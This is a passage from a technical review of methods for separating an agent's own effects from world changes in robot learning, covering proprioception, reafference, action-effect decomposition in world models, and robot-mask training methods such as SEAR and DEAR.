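Lu and colleagues attribute the loss to training the two encoders together. The predicted action is roughly the sum of a body contribution and a camera contribution, and each encoder learns only from the error remaining in that sum. Suppose a demonstration moves the gripper down by 10 millimetres. If the body's contribution already predicts 9.5, the camera's encoder has only 0.5 millimetres of error to learn from. Body readings are short and precise, so the network learns to use them first, and the camera's encoder stays poorly trained.

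This does little harm while the arm is mid-movement, but the body readings don't contain the position of the next object. To check this, Lu and colleagues ran the camera-only policy on an assembly task and let the other policy take over for ten steps at a time. The takeover hardly affected success while the arm was moving forward, but noticeably lowered it when the arm had to locate its target part.

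The remedy estimates the probability ρ that the robot is between two movements, then multiplies each update of the body encoder by 1 − ρ and a constant. At ρ = 0.9, the body encoder learns at a tenth of the rate it would at ρ = 0. With this change, the policy beat the camera-only policy on every task, so the body readings were useful. A cruder remedy, hiding the body input at random during training, did better on one task, pushing an object past a wall (79.2 per cent against 73.6). The way the features are combined also matters. Adding them instead of joining them end to end gave 95 per cent on the assembly task without any remedy, against 82 per cent for the camera alone.

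Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, removed the body input. They fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot policy, to put a pen in a holder, using demonstrations all recorded at a table 80 centimetres high. With body input, the robot succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts at that height and in none at 72 or 90 centimetres. Without body input, and with two wide-angle cameras on each wrist, it succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts at one new height and 29 of 30 at the other. Across their real-world tasks, removing body input raised the success rate from 0 to 85 per cent at new heights and from 6 to 64 per cent when objects had moved sideways. In familiar settings, policies with and without body input did about equally well.

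The failures were traced to the height reading in the body input. When that reading was shifted by hand to match the new table, the robot again succeeded in every attempt, with the body input still in place. The table never moved during training, so the gripper's height also gave its distance from the table. A body sensor thus gave information about the world, although nothing in the wiring connected it to the table. Whether dividing the encoders by sensor separates self from world therefore depends on the training data as well as on the sensors.

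Removing the body input helps only if the policy expresses its actions as movements of the hand relative to its current position. With absolute positions or joint angles, success in the new settings was zero even without body input. With the table at 100 centimetres, the policy succeeded every time with the wrist cameras alone and failed every time when it also had an overhead camera, because the pen looks much the same from the wrist at any table height. A moving viewpoint gave the Reflective-Ethical Engine a backwards margin, but it was an advantage here.

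Zhao and colleagues also moved a shirt-folding policy to a different robot, which is relevant to reusing parts of a model with a new body. After 5,000 steps of further training, the version without body input succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the version with it 33 per cent. The two robots measured hand position from different reference points, so the version with body input had to relearn what the readings meant.

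Body readings help most when the cameras can't see the body. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) edited the images given to π0.5, a successor of π0. When parts of the arm and gripper were erased from the view of the scene, the policy succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time without body input and 63.3 per cent with it. When the objects were erased from the wrist camera's view, it succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time with or without body input.

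## Separating changes the agent causes from other changes

Another way to separate self from world is to sort changes by their cause, an idea biologists developed for animals decades before engineers applied it to encoders. A camera records that a picture has changed but not why. In the Reflective-Ethical Engine's grid world, for example, the agent's own steps showed up in z_world.

### Reafference in flies and people

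A fly inside a rotating striped drum turns along with the stripes, a reflex that keeps its view steady. When the fly turns by itself in a stationary drum, the stripes sweep across its eyes in much the same way, yet the reflex doesn't turn it back. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt explained this in 1950 with the reafference principle (see *A History of Corollary Discharge*, Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020). On this account, the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command, called the efference copy, and uses it to subtract the sensory input that the movement produces. This self-produced input is called reafference. Input from any other cause is called exafference, and only exafference should trigger the reflex.

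Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested the idea by turning a fly's head upside down, which reversed the apparent direction of the stripes. Once the fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling. To see why, suppose a right turn normally moves the stripes left across the eyes at a speed of 10, written −10. The efference copy predicts −10, so the difference between the input and the prediction is 0, and the reflex does nothing. With the head upside down, the input is +10 but the prediction is still −10. The difference is 20, which looks like a drum spinning to the right, so the reflex turns the fly further right.

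The same subtraction works in robots. *Multimodal Gaze Stabilization of a Humanoid Robot based on Reafferences* (2017) describes a humanoid with reflexes that steadied its gaze but also resisted its deliberate eye and head movements. To fix this, the robot predicted the sensory result of each deliberate movement, subtracted it, and fed the reflexes only the remainder.

The best-known evidence in people comes from tickling. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999), participants moved a robot with the left hand while a second robot copied the movement and stroked the right palm. They rated these strokes as less tickly, intense and pleasant than strokes that a robot delivered by itself. The strokes became more tickly when the experimenters delayed them or changed their direction relative to the hand's movement. Dulling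 the sensation therefore required the stroke to match the movement in time and space, as it should if the brain subtracts a specific prediction.

The brain can also revise this prediction. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, participants judged whether an immediate touch or one delayed by 150 milliseconds was more ticklish. After exposure to the delay, they chose the delayed touch less often.

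Subtraction is probably only part of the explanation, though. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* reports that people felt less ticklish when they touched themselves while someone else was tickling them. The brain can't use its own motor commands to predict how another person's fingers will move, so this result suggests a more general damping of touch.

Removing reafference can also harm an agent. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) used simulated evolution to produce agents that moved towards a light even though their own motors disturbed their light sensors. Removing the disturbance could make a successful agent perform much worse, because its controller had come to use it. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) also treats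 reafference as part of perception and not only as a nuisance. This is a reason for an encoder to keep the part of a change that the agent caused, perhaps in z_self.

### Subtracting the expected shift from a latent

The Reflective-Ethical Engine applies the reafference principle to its outside view. Let w be the raw latent that the encoder computes from the current view, w_prev the raw latent one step earlier, and a the action in between. Latent Fields specifies three steps:

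1. Encode the current view to get w.
2. Predict the shift that the action should produce, s = R(w_prev, a), where R is a small learned model.
3. Subtract the shift, z_world = w − s, before smoothing the result over time.

R learns only from steps on which nothing happened except the agent's movement. Its loss is

‖R(w_prev, a) − (w − w_prev)‖²,

the squared gap between the predicted and the actual shift. The simulator labels each step as empty or eventful, so R gets clean examples. A robot in a kitchen has no such labels, and producing them would require it to separate its own effects from other events already.

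A row of four cells with the contents 0, 0, 1, 0 shows what the subtraction does. Suppose the 1 marks a hazard, the agent can see three cells at a time, and the latent is simply the view. The agent first sees (0, 0, 1). After one step to the right it sees (0, 1, 0), although nothing in the world has changed. The shift is

(0, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, −1).

If R predicts this perfectly, the corrected latent is

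(0, 1, 0) − (0, 1, −1) = (0, 0, 1),

which is the old view. If the hazard had vanished during the step, the new view would have been (0, 0, 0) and the corrected latent (0, −1, 1). This differs from the old view by −1 in the middle entry, where the hazard should have appeared. An outside event therefore shows up as a difference between the corrected latent and the old view.

According to Latent Fields' specification, the corrected latent should be close to zero on empty steps, but by the specification's formula it should equal the old view. As the agent keeps walking, the hazard still slides across the corrected latent, one step late. The method can remove the agent's movement from a single step's change, but it doesn't build a fixed map of the world.

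The example also shows a limit on R. The old view, (0, 0, 1), doesn't include the fourth cell. If that cell had also contained a hazard, the new view would have been (0, 1, 1) instead of (0, 1, 0), but the old view and action would have been the same. A predictor with the same input must give the same answer in both cases. If the cases are equally likely, predicting 0.5 for the last entry minimises squared error, but that prediction is still off by 0.5 even though the world didn't change.

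Latent Fields claims that the content of newly revealed cells is "fully available" in the old view. The example contradicts this, except where the layout follows a pattern that makes the new cell predictable. An agent that had visited the cell before could predict its content, but from memory, not from the old view.

How much this matters depends on the share of the shift that comes from new cells. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation that a model explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Suppose each cell independently contains 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives it a variance of 1/4. Each entry's shift is the difference between two cells and has a variance of 1/2, so the three entries have 3/2 in total. The old view determines the first two entries exactly and leaves 1/4 unexplained in the third. The best possible score is therefore

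R² = 1 − (1/4) / (3/2) ≈ 0.83.

For a five-by-five view where each step reveals five new cells, the same calculation gives 0.90. A predictor that receives only the agent's body state and action would score 0 unless the layout were always the same, because a step to the right is as likely to raise an entry as to lower it. So Latent Fields is wrong about the new cells but right that the old view is a better input than the body state.

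The project's measurements only partly fit this. With body state and action as inputs, R² was 0.027, close to the expected zero. Another run reached 0.118, which Latent Fields attributes to heavy smoothing of the latent and a faulty metric. For the repaired versions, the specification gives only targets, which are above 0.20 in one experiment and above 0.25 in another. Both are modest, since a predictor with an R² of 0.25 would leave three quarters of the variation from the agent's movement in z_world. However, the ceiling of 0.90 applies to raw cells, and a learned latent may have a different one.

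### From two predictions to one

Correcting the view was a step towards attributing harm to the agent. The project's original method for this made two predictions from the same z_world, one for the action the agent took and one for an alternative, and then scored the harm in each:

agent's share = harm(predicted result of actual action) − harm(predicted result of alternative).

If stepping left leads onto a hazard and stepping right doesn't, the agent's share is 1 − 0 = 1. If something would have hit the agent either way, the share is 1 − 1 = 0.

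One run of this design passed in March 2026. The average gap between the two kinds of event was 0.035, and the forward model explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the next latent. But by April, Latent Fields counted 28 failures, and no run had passed since the project moved its harm signals into a separate latent. The project retired the method for this and two other reasons: it had found no direct evidence that brains make such double predictions, and averaging the gap over every step had hidden the few steps on which harm was near.

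The failures are weak evidence against comparing actions. In one of the experiments, the agent caused 156 hazard events in one run but only 1 and 2 in the other two, so those two runs had almost nothing to measure. The lack of a biological precedent is also a weak objection to an engineering method.

The replacement uses one prediction. A comparator takes the forward model's prediction for the action the agent took, F(z_world_prev, a), and subtracts it from what the encoder then produces:

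residual = z_world − F(z_world_prev, a).

The comparator treats a small residual as a sign that the agent caused a change, and a large one as a sign that something else did. In June 2026, Latent Fields ran a smoke test, a quick check that new code works, using a z_world of 128 numbers. The residual was about 2.0 for changes the agent caused and 22.6 for outside events. The forward model's R² was 0.969. The residuals differed in the expected direction, but the project hadn't yet scheduled a proper validation, which needs a trained encoder and a balanced mix of the two kinds of event.

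### Why a prediction error does not identify the cause

The comparator measures surprise. Surprise and outside causes often go together, but either can occur without the other:

| | The model predicts it | The model fails to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm causes it | the elbow turns as commanded | the cup tips over when the arm nudges it |
| Something else causes it | a lamp blinks once a second | a gust moves the curtain |

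The comparator assigns everything in the middle column to the agent and everything in the right-hand column to the world, so it is wrong about the lamp and the cup. It also produces a small residual when nothing happens.

These errors matter for an agent meant to record the harm it does. Latent Fields gives the example of an agent that pushes a block into a vase, and says the agent is responsible for the vase's fall. If the forward model hasn't learned that blocks knock vases over, the residual will be large and the comparator will attribute the fall to something else. The agent would be recorded as responsible only for the damage it could foresee. Training the forward model further would then increase the agent's recorded responsibility, even if its behaviour stayed the same.

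An agent can easily mistake a constant outside influence for its own effects, because the influence is easy to predict. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, discuss a two-legged robot whose forward model learned on flat ground. The robot later used its prediction errors to stay upright on slopes successfully. But the model had learned the effects of gravity along with those of the robot's own commands. On Mars, where gravity is weaker, its predictions would be wrong and the robot would fail to stabilise itself.

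*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a latent world model can have a lower prediction error when given the wrong action than when given the one the agent took. This is the reverse of the tickling result, in which a mismatch between movement and touch made the touch less predictable.

### Doing nothing as the baseline

Wilkins and Stathis replace surprise with a comparison. Their baseline is the null action, written ∅, such as leaving a game controller alone. Let x be the present observation and x' the next one. The part of the change that the agent causes by taking action a is

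E[x' | x, a] − E[x' | x, ∅],

where E means the average outcome and the agent's choice of action depends only on x. The part that would have happened anyway is E[x' | x, ∅] − x. The two add up to the average total change.

This handles both cases that the comparator gets wrong. The lamp blinks whatever the arm does, so the blinking cancels out of the agent's part. If 30 per cent of nudges tip the cup over and the cup never falls by itself, the agent's part contains 0.3 of a fall, even though nobody can predict which nudges will tip it.

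In the window example, the agent that stays put still sees (0, 0, 1), while the agent that steps right sees (0, 1, 0.5) on average. The effect of the step is the difference, (0, 1, −0.5). This correctly attributes the change in the view to the agent, but the step only revealed the fourth cell and didn't change its contents. The method identifies which changes in the observation the agent caused, but not whether the agent changed the world.

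To estimate the two parts, Wilkins and Stathis train one network, f(x, a), to predict the change in the observation. They take f(x, ∅) as the outside part and f(x, a) − f(x, ∅) as the agent's part, add the two and compare the sum with the actual change:

loss = ‖[f(x, a) − f(x, ∅)] + f(x, ∅) − (x' − x)‖².

The two f(x, ∅) terms cancel and leave ‖f(x, a) − (x' − x)‖², the ordinary loss of a forward model. The separation therefore comes entirely from querying the trained model twice, once with a and once with ∅. Any forward model could be used this way if its training data included enough steps on which the agent did nothing. Without such steps, f(x, ∅) is an extrapolation.

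Wilkins and Stathis tried the method in three environments:

- In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The method recovered the effect of the push and assigned the constant pull of gravity to the outside part.
- In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a road. From images alone, the agent's part of the change was confined to the pixels around the chicken, and the outside part contained the moving cars.
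- In Artificial Ape, the agent turns its view in a three-dimensional scene while standing on a platform that also rotates. When the two rotations were opposite, they cancelled and the image hardly changed, but the method still estimated both. The platform's colour revealed which way it would turn next, which made this easier.

The Artificial Ape case is the most informative, because a method that uses only the total change would have found almost nothing to separate. Wilkins and Stathis present these results as graphs and images. They leave building the method into a planner or a reinforcement learning agent to future work, so they don't show whether the separation improves behaviour.

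The results also depend on what counts as doing nothing. For the arm at the table, it could mean cutting power to the motors or commanding them to hold their position. If the baseline is no power, the arm sags, so sagging counts as an outside effect and holding still counts as something the agent does. If the baseline is "hold", the arm stays up and sagging never appears in the outside part. Wilkins and Stathis suggest choosing the action that uses the least energy, ideally none, which would favour cutting the power.

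Corcoll and Vicente had earlier objected that doing nothing also has effects. Wilkins and Stathis reply that those effects belong to the environment by definition. This definition is reasonable for physics but awkward for assigning moral responsibility, because a robot that watches a cup roll off the table when it could easily have caught it would count as having caused nothing.

The comparison also covers only one step. A cup that is still sliding from a push one second ago would keep sliding if the arm now did nothing, so its motion counts as an outside effect. Wilkins and Stathis propose comparing the result of the action followed by a series of null actions with the result of null actions throughout, but they haven't tested this.

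### Splitting the change in a latent

In DWM, Zhang, Du and colleagues apply nearly the same baseline to latents. The action effect is whatever remains after subtracting the world effect, so it includes any interaction between the two, such as a push that works differently on a block that is already sliding.

The agent and other causes can move the same object at once. When the agent pushes a block down a slope, part of the block's motion comes from the push and part from gravity, so assigning the block to z_self or z_world can't separate the two. Zhang, Du and colleagues make this objection to models with a separate branch that receives no actions. DWM instead splits the predicted latent into a sum of two vectors, each with the same number of dimensions as the original.

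During training, the ordinary prediction head outputs the whole next latent, ẑ, and DWM's second output, the world head, gives ẑ_w. The action part is the difference, ẑ_a = ẑ − ẑ_w. The total loss is

L = L_model + 0.3 × L_contrast + 0.5 × L_orth

with the weights that worked best. L_model is the original world model's loss, which makes ẑ match the real next latent.

L_contrast makes the world head ignore the action. For each situation i in a batch, training runs the model once with the real action and once with an action borrowed from another example, then scales the world head's two outputs to length 1, giving u_i and v_i. The loss is

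−log [ exp(u_i · v_i / 0.07) / Σ_j exp(u_i · v_j / 0.07) ],

averaged over the batch and over a second version with u and v exchanged. It is small when the world head gives nearly the same output for both actions and a different output for other situations. With only two situations in the batch, a similarity of 0.9 within a situation and 0.5 between situations gives a loss of about 0.003. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69, so a world head that gives the same output everywhere does badly.

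L_orth is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between ẑ_w and ẑ_a. It is 0 when the two vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. It is meant to stop them from carrying the same information.

However, neither added loss uses the null action or compares ẑ_w with what happens when the agent stops. The world head could satisfy L_contrast without predicting any sliding, by reproducing the present situation, which is the same for every action. L_orth can even penalise the correct answer. Suppose the latent were the agent's position, (10, 0), with a drift of (4, 2) and a move of (3, 0). The correct world part is (14, 2) and the correct action part is (3, 0). These point in almost the same direction, so the loss is 0.99. LeWM's 192-number latent may represent positions in a way that avoids this, but L_orth doesn't guarantee it.

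For their tests, Zhang, Du and colleagues added a steady outside influence to three standard tasks. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal:

| Task | Added influence | LeWM without it | LeWM with it | LeWM trained with DWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a target | gravity drags the block | 94.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Move a two-joint arm to a pose | gravity swings the arm | 82.0% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
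| Reach a target in two rooms | constant drift | 94.0% | 60.0% | 76.7% |

Models trained with two other objectives for disentangling latents, which don't separate the effects by cause, scored within about 6 points of plain LeWM on every task. DWM also did about as well as LeWM on the original tasks, which had no outside influence to separate. Each percentage averages three runs of the planner's random search on a fixed set of 50 starts and goals. The averages don't show how much the scores would vary if the models were retrained from scratch.

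The prediction errors fell more sharply than the success rates rose. On the block task, the one-step error fell from 0.372 to 0.038, but the agent still failed in more than half of its attempts. LeWM and DWM each train their own encoder, so errors in their latents aren't strictly comparable. The arm's error is easier to compare because it is measured in radians, and it fell from 0.046 to 0.033. In a harder task, catching a ball on a string in a cup, success rose only from 36.8 to 42.8 per cent.

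Zhang, Du and colleagues also varied the loss weights on the block task. L_contrast alone raised success from 32 to 40 per cent, and adding L_orth raised it to 42 or 44 per cent, depending on its weight. They conclude that both losses are necessary. But each setting had only 50 attempts, so adding L_orth produced just one or two more successes, which is weak evidence that it helps.

The evidence that the two parts behave differently is better. When the researchers varied the action and held the history fixed, the variance of the world head's output was only 0.2 to 1.1 per cent of the main prediction's. When they changed the direction and strength of gravity, DWM still succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts, compared with 30 per cent for LeWM, and the action part kept almost the same direction (cosine 0.9991). The action part therefore seems to contain little of gravity's effect. One could test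 whether the world part contains it by stopping the agent, letting the block slide and comparing the block's path with ẑ_w.

### Separating an action from luck

Comparing an action with doing nothing gives the action's average effect, but an agent may need to know what it caused on one occasion. Suppose the forward model predicts that a push will move a cup 5 centimetres and that the cup will otherwise stay still. The arm pushes, a gust blows at the same moment, and the cup moves 8 centimetres. The average effect of the push is 5 centimetres, and the other 3 are a prediction error. Wilkins and Stathis treat such errors as faults in the model that training should reduce, so they don't attribute them to either the push or the gust.

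*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) sets out the standard procedure for working out what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. The model first infers the hidden circumstances, including the gust, from what happened. It then changes the action and predicts the outcome again in the same circumstances. An ordinary world model skips the inference and predicts what usually follows each action.

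*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what actually happened can't answer such questions by itself. Its training data never contain the same gust with two different actions. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, though, there is a shortcut that doesn't require identifying the gust. With μ(z, a) as the model's average prediction, the outcome under another action b is approximately

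z' + μ(z, b) − μ(z, a).

For the cup, with b as the null action, this gives 8 + 0 − 5 = 3 centimetres. The observed outcome already includes the gust, so the model has to predict only the difference between the two actions' effects. The Reflective-Ethical Engine's retired method used predictions for both actions, so it had no record of the disturbance. The shortcut fails when the action changes the effect of the disturbance. If the arm was sheltering the cup from the wind as it pushed, the gust would have moved the cup more than 3 centimetres without the arm there.

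*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals of this kind to train a policy. Many reinforcement learning methods make an action more likely if a high total reward followed it, so they can reinforce a useless push that happened to coincide with a helpful gust of wind. Kim and colleagues' method subtracts the reward that a different choice would have earned under the same random events. If the agent earned 10 and would have earned 9 with the other choice, the action gets credit for 1. They prove that, under certain conditions, this reduces noise in training without biasing it. In settings where the environment was harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions, their counterfactual models were easier to learn than ordinary world models and led to better policies.

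## Using an image mask of the agent's body

Sorting changes by cause requires a forward model that can predict what each action does. An agent mask more directly shows an encoder where the agent is, because the encoder can learn z_self by learning to reproduce the mask.

### Training an encoder with a robot mask

Gmelin and colleagues call their method SEAR, short for Structured Environment-Agent Representations. It builds on DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns from images without a world model. DrQ-v2 trains a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow an action, and a policy, which learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. SEAR keeps both and changes how the encoder learns:

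1. The encoder turns the last three camera images, each 84 by 84 pixels, into a vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. SEAR cuts this vector into two halves, z_R (here z_self) and z.
3. One decoder tries to reproduce the robot mask from z_R.
4. Another decoder tries to reproduce the camera images from z.
5. Training adds the errors of both decoders to the critic's error and adjusts the encoder to reduce the total.

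With the weights that Gmelin and colleagues chose, the total is

L = L_critic + 0.01 × L_recon + 0.0025 × L_mask.

L_recon is the squared difference between the real and reproduced images. L_mask is based on the decoder's prediction of whether each pixel belongs to the robot. If the decoder gives a probability p that a pixel belongs to the robot, the loss is −log p when it does and −log(1 − p) when it doesn't. For a robot pixel, the loss is 0.11 when p = 0.9 and 2.30 when p = 0.1. L_mask tended to settle at about four times L_recon, so the weights make the two count about equally.

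The agent needs masks only during training. Afterwards it acts from camera images alone.

### What the two halves contain

The second half, z, also has to encode the robot, so it is not a pure z_world. The project's web page calls z the "environment-centric latent", but in the paper Gmelin and colleagues treat z_R as a processed version of z, which makes sense only if z already contains the robot. They could have trained z toward a purer z_world by blanking out the robot's pixels and having z reproduce only the rest.

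SEAR doesn't keep information about the world out of z_R either. L_mask penalises missing information about the robot but not extra information about the cup. The mask even contains some information about the cup, because it is taken from the simulator's rendering of the scene and has a cup-shaped hole wherever the cup is in front of the arm. z_R has to encode that hole to reproduce the mask.

Gmelin and colleagues looked for a division in the encoder's last image-processing layer. Some channels responded mostly around the robot and others mostly around objects, more so than in DrQ-v2. The researchers don't claim full disentanglement, because the next layer can mix all the channels before SEAR splits the vector in two. Each half has a different training target, but these channel responses don't establish that the halves function separately.

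### How much SEAR helped

Gmelin and colleagues tested SEAR on 18 simulated tasks with five kinds of body:

| Tasks | Body | SEAR compared with the best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 table-top tasks | Sawyer arm | faster on many, highest final score on three |
| 3 kitchen tasks | Franka arm | ahead on one, level on two |
| 3 hand tasks | Adroit hand | ahead on two, level on one |
| 2 tasks with random background pictures | a walker, and a cup that catches a ball | ahead on both |

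The baselines were DrQ-v2 and three versions of it, each with an extra training target. One reproduced the whole image from an undivided latent, one filled in hidden patches, and one, called CURL, learned to match altered copies of the same image. SEAR matched or outperformed earlier methods over the 18 tasks, which is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that it outperforms them.

None of these baselines received a mask, so SEAR's lead could come from the extra information instead of the split. Two further tests address this. In one, DrQ-v2 received the mask at every step along with the camera image, but still did worse than SEAR on both tasks tested. The other, mentioned earlier, kept the mask as a training target without dividing the latent, and performance fell. This is the paper's best evidence that the split itself helps, though it doesn't show that the two halves hold different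 information.

The masks don't have to be exact. Gmelin and colleagues randomly deleted robot pixels from some masks and blurred others into rough outlines. On two tasks, this lowered performance a little, but SEAR still beat the baselines.

Gmelin and colleagues also tested whether the encoder helps agents learn new tasks. They trained agents on ten table-top tasks together, then trained them further on other tasks with the same arm. SEAR learned many of the new tasks faster than the baselines and matched the best baseline on the rest. The experiments don't establish how much of this advantage comes from better transfer, since SEAR also learned single tasks faster. When one agent had to learn 50 tasks at once, SEAR only matched the baselines.

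### Dropping the image decoder

Pore, Muradore and Dall'Alba (2024), in *DEAR*, changed how the second half learns. They call the halves z_A (z_self) and z_E (z_world). As in SEAR, a decoder reproduces the robot mask from z_A, but no decoder reproduces the image. Instead, a second loss pushes the two vectors towards right angles:

L = L_RL + α × L_mask + β × |cos(z_A, z_E)|.

L_RL is the loss of the reinforcement learning algorithm, which is again DrQ-v2. The cosine term is DWM's L_orth applied to the two halves of the latent. The policy receives both vectors, joined end to end.

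Pore and colleagues tested DEAR on three tasks with changing backgrounds and on two kitchen tasks. They report that it needed at least 25 per cent less experience than SEAR on the first three, and about 10 per cent less than the baselines on the kitchen tasks. DEAR also had fewer trainable parameters than SEAR (14.1 million compared with 16.2 million) and took less time per episode (16.1 seconds compared with 18.0).

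The larger gain on changing backgrounds makes sense because SEAR's image decoder forces z to encode a new random picture in every episode, even though the picture is irrelevant to the task. DEAR has no such decoder, so its encoder can ignore the picture.

Most of DEAR's benefit came from the mask. When Pore and colleagues trained the agent with only the cosine loss, it did no better than plain DrQ-v2. It did clearly better with only the mask loss, and best with both. DEAR also maintained its performance with 80 per cent noise in the masks.

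### The error in DEAR's derivation

Pore and colleagues also derive their method from probability theory, but the derivation doesn't work. They want an encoder that makes both the agent's image X_A and the environment's image X_E probable. If the two are independent given the latents, their probabilities multiply:

p(X_A, X_E | z_A, z_E) = p(X_A | z_A) × p(X_E | z_E).

The paper adds the two probabilities instead of multiplying them, and requires the sum to be at most 1. Suppose z_A gives the correct agent image a probability of 0.8 and z_E gives the correct environment image 0.5. The probability of both is the product, 0.4. The sum is 1.3, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

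The next step replaces p(X_E | z_E) with 1 − p(X_A | z_A). This makes the two parts compete, so that the better z_A encodes the robot, the worse z_E has to encode the surroundings. With q for p(X_A | z_A), and leaving out the averages, the quantity to maximise becomes

J = log q + log(1 − q) = log(q − q²).

J is highest at q = 0.5, so an encoder that was certain about the robot would score worse than one that was half certain. The derivation then wrongly expands log(q − q²) as log q − log q², which equals −log q, and concludes that J is at least −log q. But at q = 0.5, J is −1.39 and −log q is 0.69. Raising this supposed lower bound would also require lowering q, which would make the encoder predict the robot worse, whereas the mask loss makes it predict the robot better.

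Multiplying the probabilities correctly would give

log p(X_A | z_A) + log p(X_E | z_E),

which has one reconstruction term for the robot and one for its surroundings. DEAR includes only the first. The derivation therefore doesn't support the claim that the robot's mask is enough to teach z_E about the environment. The cosine loss can't do this either, because any vector perpendicular to z_A satisfies it, and perpendicular vectors can still carry the same information. Whatever z_E learns about the cup has to come from the reward, through the critic.

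The experiments don't depend on the derivation. They show that SEAR's gains don't require reproducing the whole image and that a robot mask can speed up learning without doing so, but they don't show that z_E represents the environment.

### Rewarding change outside the robot

A mask can also remove the robot from the image. *ALAN* (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, 2023) used one this way to help a real Franka arm explore two toy kitchens without any task reward. An agent that explores by seeking prediction errors can spend much of its time on its own arm, which is large in the image and hard to predict.

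ALAN erases the robot from the first image of an attempt and from the current one, then compares the two. Pixels that differ enough form a "change image". The robot plans actions to produce large changes, and also actions whose effects on the change image are uncertain, as measured by how much the predictions of several trained models differ.

After 100 to 150 attempts at exploring each object, Mendonca and colleagues gave the robot pictures of goals and had it use its recorded experience to reach them. LEXA, an earlier method, explores without erasing the arm. The success rates come from ten trials each:

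| Goal | LEXA | Seeking change only | ALAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Pick up the knife | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Open the fridge | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| Open the top shelf | 0% | 90% | 80% |

The gap between LEXA and the other two methods is large, though ten trials are few. Mendonca and colleagues found that LEXA collected data to correct its predictions of the arm, as expected. All the methods used an object detector in the same way, to place the gripper near the object at the start.

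ALAN doesn't divide its latent into self and world parts. Its world model reproduces the whole image, including the robot, and has an extra output for the change image. The result supports separating self from world in the exploration reward, which doesn't require a divided encoder. The mask removes only the robot, so ALAN would count a curtain moving in the wind as change even if the arm hadn't touched it.

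### Keeping the robot and the objects, but not the background

*Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and Fox, 2025) separates what matters to the task from the rest of the image. Its method, Segmentation Dreamer, changes only the decoder's target image in DreamerV3. The encoder still receives the full camera image, but the decoder has to reproduce only the robot and the objects needed for the task. For the arm at the table, the target image includes the arm and the cup but not the curtain.

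Kim and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of six simulated control tasks with videos of driving cars. DreamerV3 failed on all six. Segmentation Dreamer, given exact masks from the simulator, did about as well on most of the tasks as DreamerV3 did with the original backgrounds.

The running cheetah was an exception. Its mask covered the body but left out the ground, and performance fell short. With the ground added to the mask, the agent learned faster and performed better. Supplying only a body mask would be the same mistake in any task that depends on contact.

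Without a simulator, the masks have to come from a segmentation model, a network that labels the pixels of an image. Kim and colleagues adapted one using a single labelled example, so it often missed parts of the robot. To reduce the effect of these mistakes, they trained a second decoder to predict the mask. Where the segmentation model labelled a pixel irrelevant but this decoder predicted it was relevant, they ignored the pixel's error.

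The table compares this version with two others. One also applies the mask to the encoder's input. The other, which Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier version of the paper, lets the mask decoder's errors adjust the latent. The scores are average rewards over four runs:

| Task | Standard version | Mask also applied to the input | Mask decoder also trains the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
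| Swing up a pole | 730 | 565 | 439 |
| The same, with rare rewards | 521 | 457 | 112 |
| Run as a cheetah | 619 | 524 | 376 |
| Stand as a hopper | 846 | 689 | 587 |
| Reach a target | 597 | 642 | 273 |
| Run as a walker | 730 | 589 | 407 |

The results in the middle column are consistent with SEAR's finding that a mask is more useful as a training target than as an input, though several of the differences are within the noise. A segmentation error in the input hides part of the scene from the agent, while an error in the target only makes the encoder's training signal slightly inaccurate.

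The last column seems to contradict SEAR's finding that learning to predict the mask improved the encoder. But Segmentation Dreamer's latent is undivided, and it already learns the robot's shape from the masked colour image. Its masks also came from an imperfect segmentation model, while SEAR's main results used exact ones. When Kim and colleagues had exact masks for a wheeled robot following a lane, the version that reproduced only the segmentation map scored 116 on a real track, the version that reproduced colours scored 106, and DreamerV3 scored −120. A mask can therefore be a good training target, but perhaps not when it is inaccurate and the same latent must also be used to reproduce a richer target.

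The lane-following masks marked the lane rather than the robot, so Segmentation Dreamer can help a robot that never appears in its own camera image. SEAR gives no benefit in that case.

### When separating the robot is not enough

*DOCIR* (Emukpere, Deffayet and colleagues, 2025) uses masks to split each camera image into three, showing the robot, the objects to handle and the obstacles. The same network encodes each image separately, and the policy receives the three encodings joined together. In simulation, the trained robot picked up a specified cube from a table with three cubes and two plates in 95 per cent of attempts. A version that encoded every object separately succeeded 49 per cent of the time when the target changed between attempts.

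Emukpere and colleagues then merged two of the three groups at a time. Combining the robot with either the target objects or the obstacles worked about as well as keeping all three groups separate. When they separated only the robot from everything else, the policy failed to learn.

This is evidence against relying on a self-world division alone for such tasks, but it doesn't show that the division is harmful. The mask of the target objects also identifies which cube to pick up, and merging targets with obstacles removes that information. The policy also received joint readings, so it had the arm's position without the robot mask. Emukpere and colleagues kept the robot separate because they expect this to make skills easier to transfer to a different robot, but they did not test this.

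### Predicting future masks

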